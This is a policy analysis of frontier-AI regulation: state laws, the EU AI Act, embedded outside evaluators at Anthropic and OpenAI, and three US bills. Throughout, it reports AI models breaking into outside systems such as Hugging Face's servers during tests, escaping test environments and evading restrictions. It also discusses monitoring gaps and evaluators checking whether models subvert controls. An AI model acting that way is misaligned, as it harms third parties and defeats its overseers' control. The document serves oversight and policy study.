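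New York's law is distinctive in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The office can write detailed rules and consider requiring more information from developers, and large developers pay its costs. From 1 January 2027, these developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a statement identifying the company, its main owners and the people officials can contact.

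Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. The laws' shared definitions support the second view. A company could write one framework for all three states, meet the 72-hour deadline in each and hire the auditor that Illinois requires. This could change, because the White House has ordered lawsuits against state AI laws and Congress is considering federal AI legislation.

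### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, as the European Commission explains. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A model falls into this category if evaluations show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it does. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities, a threshold one-tenth of the American states'.

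Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials have limited time and need a simple way to choose which models to examine. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so a developer with a very efficient training method would be less certain of avoiding the rules in Europe than in California.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties go further than the state laws, because a developer could follow its own framework, as California requires, and still break EU law if its safeguards were too weak to reduce the risk.

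A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties, but a company that doesn't follow it still has to obey the Act. Caputo praised an early draft for requiring a Safety and Security Framework, in which each company sets out how it will investigate its models' risks and what it will do about them. The draft was also meant to cover AI agents and other systems built from several parts, because the Act refers mainly to single models.

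Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed procedure, in force since 10 August. The procedure lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and lets the company respond to preliminary findings in writing. Only 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

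### The first enforcement test

By early September the Commission had asked several developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the developers. On 9 October it held a special meeting of its scientific advisers about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

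Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that its requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

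These questions concern development practice, and the Act may not let the Commission penalize a developer for a bad answer, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the July tests, since the break-ins happened during testing.

The exemption fits OpenAI's prototype much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype, while Sol was already on the market. The Commission could argue that a developer has to keep assessing the risks of a model it sells, and that a break-in during a test is evidence about those risks. OpenAI could reply that the test was still research, since it used the model without the public version's safeguards. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had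 not planned for its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). They said formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

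If the Commission opens a case and wins, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. If the Commission loses because of the exemption, developers could run dangerous internal tests on models not yet on the market without breaking the Act's rules on systemic risk. EU legislators would then have to narrow the exemption so that the rules cover such tests. They could avoid burdening ordinary research by limiting the change to models with systemic risk.

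### Failures inside and outside a developer's control

These laws are most useful against loss of control inside the developer. They require companies to think about internal use in advance and give officials some information about it. The European duty to reduce risk could also force a company to change a dangerous practice, unless the exemption prevents it.

These laws are less useful once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer must assess the model before release, which may prevent some misuse and accidents. Afterwards, it can report only the incidents it hears about. All three jurisdictions also let members of the public report incidents, which could help when the operator of a downloaded model is the first to notice a problem. A state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

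The state laws require companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but don't set a minimum level of security, such as RAND's SL3. None of the laws would reveal a secret programme in a country that doesn't recognise them.

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out concentration of power. A company's use of its models to gain control over an industry would not meet the definition unless somebody died or property suffered great damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York's list of owners would help the state see who controls each developer, but would not limit how the owners use that control.

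### Should the law say how safe is safe enough?

A company can obey SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. The framework has to cover every topic on the state's list, but the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. The Illinois audits have the same limit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards.

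The laws could even encourage developers to make vague promises instead of ambitious ones. A developer that promises to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, but then lets such a test continue, could be fined $1 million. A competitor that promised only to "review" such events could let the same test continue and owe nothing.

SB 1047 would have set a firmer standard. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, meaning certain mass-casualty events or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages if they did not. A court could have found a company's precautions inadequate regardless of the commitments in its framework. But the ruling would usually have come after the harm, and developers would not have known in advance exactly what counted as "reasonable".

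Supporters of disclosure reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. They think that, for now, laws should mainly help the public and officials learn the answers. Safety tests written into law in mid-2024 would have predated o1, which changed how developers improve their models. If companies have to publish their methods instead, researchers can compare them, and legislators can later require the ones that work.

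That process depends on people being able to see the results. Safety frameworks are public, but companies may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Their reports on internal use stay confidential in California, New York and Illinois. The states will publish only combined, anonymous information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outside researchers will therefore learn much more about companies' commitments than about their internal practices.

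The argument from uncertainty is also stronger for some rules than for others. Experts reasonably disagree about how much knowledge of virology makes a model too dangerous to release. There is much less doubt about basic precautions for hacking tests, such as keeping them off the internet. A legislature could require precautions like these now and leave companies to write and publish their own rules on questions researchers have not settled.

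## Outside evaluators inside the labs

Under the state laws, officials learn about a frontier lab mostly from what the lab reports about itself. This reliance on self-reporting is the main weakness of regulating development practice, because outsiders can't see whether staff stopped a dangerous experiment or ignored an alert. In the second half of 2026, although no law required it, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting experts from other organisations, known as embedded evaluators, work in their offices and examine models and records that the public never sees.

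### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal and criticizes it.

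On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started bringing in independent evaluators, beginning with METR. The six METR evaluators have company computers and office space. According to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators can see this material in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture also work with Anthropic, but they have less access and narrower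 rights to publish.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with a pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a more limited programme. The terms appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each of the four organisations has an agreed subject:

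- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to get round their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training.

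Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply if, for example, an engineer said that a manager had overridden a safety alert. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

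Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another important limit. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. A model of this kind was the main driver of the July attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendency in a newer prototype, OpenAI and its board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the finding, but the public would not.

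| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Internal tools and systems in general | Whether models subvert controls | Internal alignment tests |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information | Any non-public information |
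| What else the evaluator can't publish | No further limit announced | Unconfirmed statements by staff | Results on internal-only models |
| Can it disclose that redactions affected its findings? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it could end | Anthropic can revoke access, according to Gyges | The term expires | The term expires; both sides intend a more complete assessment in early 2027 |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR published its first findings from inside Anthropic a week after its staff finished the work, so Anthropic's review can't have delayed the findings for long.

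### What evaluators have found so far

Preparing for an outside review has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. The company's July scan of test runs found three break-ins by Claude but left out a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have looked again.

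Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, they conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on tasks with clearly defined goals as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement very uncertain too.

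The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in a private version and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement made the result sound more reassuring than the private analysis did, though it was not false.

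Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, since details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR could at least describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

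The same work led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's best-known verdict on Anthropic came from a lighter review without embedded access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far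 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer needs a new argument for the next one. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already raised its own risk assessment from "very low" to "low". In separate exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, METR also found gaps in the companies' internal monitoring.

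### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Some US government examiners work inside the largest banks all year. They read internal records, question staff and get to know the business, so they can notice problems between formal reports. Six people from METR could learn about Anthropic in the same way, and would be harder to mislead than a reviewer who receives one document.

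The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR lacks their authority. A bank examiner works for an agency that can demand records and order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't expel an examiner for writing a critical report. METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but it can't stop a training run or fine the company. Gyges argues that METR's position depends on Anthropic's consent and that presenting it as a meaningful check could help the company avoid real oversight. The second claim goes too far on the evidence so far, because Anthropic's evaluators have published findings that support stricter rules.

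Bank examiners also have more settled standards. A bank must hold a certain amount of capital, and an examiner can calculate whether it does. No similar figure shows whether a model is misaligned, so METR has to use its judgement.

METR informs the public more than a bank examiner does, because examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. A legislature could give evaluators a legal right of access like that of bank examiners and require them to publish their main conclusions.

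### The White House deadline

The Trump administration has asked six companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump on 29 September. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

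The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

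The SI Force can't use the accord to compel any of this. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a date carries no penalty. The companies may hesitate to offend an administration that took Anthropic's models off the market in June, but that pressure comes from other legal powers, and nobody can predict when officials would use them.

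The timetable also sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still have met the deadline. Its auditor might start work a month before the company had any minimum standards to audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have already linked their evaluators to the accord, so the deadline could matter more at the other four companies. Illinois law will require yearly audits, but only from 2028.

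### Too few people and unfinished tests

Two and a half full-time evaluators are very few for a company that was running about 30,000 AI research agents at once. The evaluators have to choose a handful of questions and rely on the company's staff to point them to the right records. METR is also working at OpenAI, and up to six companies may be looking for auditors in the same month.

Money could help, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. A large firm such as Accenture can assign many people quickly, but those people would need to understand how AI tests go wrong. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

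The tests are immature. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.1 to 2.9 times their previous rate, depending on how it analysed the data, so an auditor could not honestly certify a single number.

An outside evaluator who can ask questions and get a bad argument corrected is useful, even if nobody can yet measure the risk precisely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim about risk, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

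### Whether evaluators can stay independent

METR acknowledges some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these studies, though the companies supply computing. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined.

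METR's published criticism is evidence against simple capture. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, which is an easy conclusion for a company to accept. Evaluators' independence would be tested more if they decided that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep running, because they might worry about losing access to every later model.

Secrets can also leak through evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and that they use code names when discussing them. These precautions make a leak less likely. Evaluators can also do most of their work without taking a copy of the weights.

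### When a company says no

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that four companies joined earlier in 2026. METR needed the companies' approval to publish private information. A company could also withdraw without METR announcing it, so if one had left because it disliked the questions, outsiders might never have learned of it. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the process.

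The newer agreements make refusals easier to see. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Apollo used that right in early December, when it said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent it from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Disclosing a refusal can embarrass a company into giving more access, but the disclosure itself doesn't give evaluators the missing records.

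A law could require labs to give evaluators access, and the proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Government evaluators are not necessarily independent either. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even if a company can't remove evaluators, a president who wants a rival's model delayed or a favoured company's model approved may still pressure them. Fixed terms and a right to publish would protect them from some of that pressure.

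## Three US bills of late 2026 compared

An embedded evaluator who finds a dangerous model can warn the public but can't stop the company from using it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals, none of them law, that would let federal officials do so. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how early the government could step in.

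### What each bill would do

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version on 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified its models as the source of the intrusion at Hugging Face. That version is still with a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The revised bill relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

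Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also uses independent verification organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called for a law placing independent monitors in all AI companies.

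The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

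| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, in the July version | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release of a frontier model |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Internal use | Emergency orders could cover it, in the July version | The approval rule applies to release | Tests come first |
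| What officials can block | Dangerous models | Any release they have not approved | Release of unacceptably dangerous models; emergency halts |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No binding federal standards | Not part of the approval rule | Officials could require them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### A licence to release a model

Release licensing has been proposed before. OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before the US government turned against strict regulation. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the most powerful developers submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric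 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising what the Trump administration already does informally.

If officials do nothing, perhaps because the regulator is short of staff, a model stays unreleased under licensing but can be released if they only have the power to block it. Licensing therefore protects the public better from misuse and from accidents after release. But it means that delays by the regulator do more harm to the company and to customers waiting for a harmless model.

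A licence does much less to control what happens before release. A model awaiting approval is still on the company's servers, where a thief can try to steal it and the company's own agents can use it. Licensing could lengthen this stage. If officials refused approval, the company might keep the model for its own research and gain an advantage that no competitor or customer could share.

Companies also need a way to challenge a refusal, which Anthropic lacked in practice during the 18 days of the June export order. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a separate proposal from Senate negotiators would let companies challenge a refusal in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In September the negotiators were still arguing about who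 should run the safety tests.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, brought limits on the speed of AI development into the debate. The signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development, a more modest request than an immediate pause.

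Their request makes sense because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. A shared limit would reduce that risk, but only if each company could check that the others were obeying it, and no system for checking exists.

Later evidence made the subject harder to dismiss. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Faster progress leaves evaluators less time to understand one model before the company builds the next.

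Members of Congress have responded in very different ways. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides' office describes as a direct response to the letter, would have the government's testing centre CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own, but would not limit that development. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

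### What a limit on pace would control

SAFE falls between those two bills. It would let CAISI require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

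No rule about released weights could do the same. Suppose officials allowed a company's best model to double its score on a set of research tasks at most once every six months. A company that scored 10 in January could reach 20 in July. If an internal model scored 40 in July while the company's only released model scored 15, the company would have broken the limit, but an official who examined the released model's weights would find no violation.

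An official also can't tell from the weights who did the research. A team of people and a group of AI agents could produce equally capable models, and one of those models could pass every release test. To learn whether people had made the important decisions, the official would need the company's records of its experiments. The company might never release the model doing the research, so a release rule might never apply to that model.

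A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce with today's measurements. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate of improvement. If the legal limit were 1.5 times that rate, whether the company had broken the law would depend on which estimate was used.

Inputs are easier to count. A regulator could cap the computing power that agents use for AI research, or the number of agents working at once. But a company that found a more efficient method could still make rapid progress within the cap, a weakness that compute thresholds share.

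Human oversight is also difficult to specify, because a person can approve an experiment without understanding it. People at Anthropic read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that its monitors flag each week. A rule requiring people to read 1% of them would raise that number to 1,000, which might catch more problems but would slow the work and still leave 99,000 unread.

The phrase about companies stating their own bounds leaves open whether CAISI can reject a company's figure. That power would make the rule much stronger. If CAISI has to accept whatever limit a company chooses, even a generous one, the rule would resemble California's, under which developers write their own safety frameworks.

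### One model under the three bills

Suppose a US company has $2 billion in annual revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI development over three years. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to use it for its own research for four months, then publish the weights. The model is very good at hacking, and during training it learned to get around restrictions when its tools break. Assume each bill is fully in force and FRONTIER keeps the definitions and emergency powers of its July version.

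*Training.* FRONTIER would not stop the training run. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, counting substantial later modifications, so the company would be a frontier developer. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Because of its size, it would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. MONITOR's approval rule would not stop the run either, because it applies later. SAFE would let officials limit computing power or the growth of capabilities. If the run would exceed a limit they had set, the company would have to shrink or postpone it.

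*Internal use.* SAFE's evaluators would test the model before the company's agents could use it. If they found the tendency to evade restrictions and the government's standards covered it, the company would have to fix the problem first. MONITOR's approval rule would let the company use the model for the full four months. FRONTIER would require no advance approval, but the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model even inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay.

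The emergency order could help only if someone first told the Secretary about the danger. An incident report might do so, but only after something went wrong. An employee might know sooner, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

To release the model openly under MONITOR, the company would apply for approval and a verification organisation would examine the model. If the testers recognised how well it could hack, officials could refuse. Officials could also refuse under SAFE, after a government test. Under FRONTIER, the company would not need permission, so officials would have to block the release before the company uploaded the files. Once people had downloaded them, officials could not recover the copies under any of the three bills.

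A company that never planned to release the model would avoid MONITOR's gate. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. If an efficient training method had needed only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would also have fallen below FRONTIER's July threshold.

SAFE would also need strict rules for isolating the government's own tests, since the July break-in happened during a test. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, saw a similar gap in FRONTIER and pushed for language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

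### Open weights and liability

Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open-weight models in any of the bills. If MONITOR's "release" includes publishing weights, as the word normally does, the developer of an open model would need approval just as the developer of a closed one would. But for an open model, only the first approval would be useful. Testers would have to try the model with its safeguards removed and after hostile fine-tuning, because some people who downloaded it would make those changes.

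This would probably slow approval and make refusals more common for open models, even if the law treated all models alike. A refusal might also lead to a First Amendment case, since no court has decided whether weights are protected speech.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On that description, Hugging Face could have sought its costs from OpenAI after the July attack, even though OpenAI had never released the main model involved. A developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to monitor its tests, including those that no official knows about.

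Liability would do less about misuse, because a criminal who tells a model to break into a bank intends the attack. It would also be hard to apply to open weights. A stranger might fine-tune a downloaded model, connect it to a company's network by mistake and lose control of it. The original developer may have had no influence over either mistake. Few companies would publish capable models if they had to pay anyway, but if they never had to pay, they could publish the weights to escape responsibility for dangerous tendencies the model had from the start. Congress would have to decide how much later changes to a model should affect the original developer's liability.

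### From overriding state laws to keeping them

The first version of Trahan and Obernolte's proposal, a June discussion draft, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of ARI, who objected that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The July bill would have overridden only new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, welcomed the narrower override and called that bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

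Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that without one, a company might have to prepare three audits and three sets of reports for officials, with much the same information in each. Trahan's office had tried to answer the critics without giving up that advantage. Under the June draft, state attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government so that Washington would not be "a single point of failure", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

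Shared enforcement would let California sue a company that broke the national standard, which would help if federal officials ignored the violation. But California could not set a stronger standard if the federal one were weak. The newer bills avoid this problem but leave companies with more paperwork.

Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, and Maloy praised it for leaving Utah and other states room to set their own safeguards. The Senate negotiators' draft, by contrast, would have overridden state AI laws.

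### Waiting 18 months

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, people could download models that hack as well as today's best closed ones long before then.

The bill's emergency powers partly answer this objection, since the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately. Jacobs said these powers were for a "serious and immediate danger". Officials could use them against a danger they already knew about, but the evaluators who might discover one would arrive later. State laws would continue to apply in the meantime.

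Officials need time to hire evaluators and write standards that a court will uphold. They need much less time to require a developer to run hacking tests without internet access or to report an agent that escapes. Congress could put duties like these into effect within weeks and leave the harder standards for later.

### Who would influence the rules

Companies can weaken regulation by helping to write it. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after a backlash from safety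 advocates.

In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and nineteen other organisations asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and examination of models before both internal and external deployment. SAFE comes closest to meeting these requests. FRONTIER has independent checks, but without binding standards a verification organisation might only be able to confirm that a company had kept its own promises.

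Government evaluators would depend less on the companies' goodwill than METR does, but would be more exposed to political pressure. Court appeals and the survival of state laws would limit the damage from that pressure, but neither would help much if the office had too few experts to question what companies told it. The LessWrong essay on FRONTIER's implementing office makes a similar complaint about the July bill, which would have had officials license the outside verifiers.

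### Small developers

Audits take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the auditing and data-sharing requirements in the June draft. FRONTIER's sponsors responded by tying the duties to company size. The July version required independent audits only for developers with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that the bill focused on a handful of companies.

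These limits would spare nearly every start-up and university, and would leave a smaller gap than California's $500 million revenue test. But a well-funded company with no sales would still avoid the audit. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test. Auditing companies that meet either test would not be a good solution, because the revenue test alone would then include many modest businesses.

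### Developers outside the United States

None of these bills would let US officials inspect Moonshot's offices in Beijing. The July FRONTIER Act covered any developer operating in US interstate or foreign commerce, so a foreign company that sold its model to Americans might have legal duties under it. Officials could threaten the company's US sales but would struggle to stop it from publishing weights on a foreign website. They would also learn nothing about a secret government programme.

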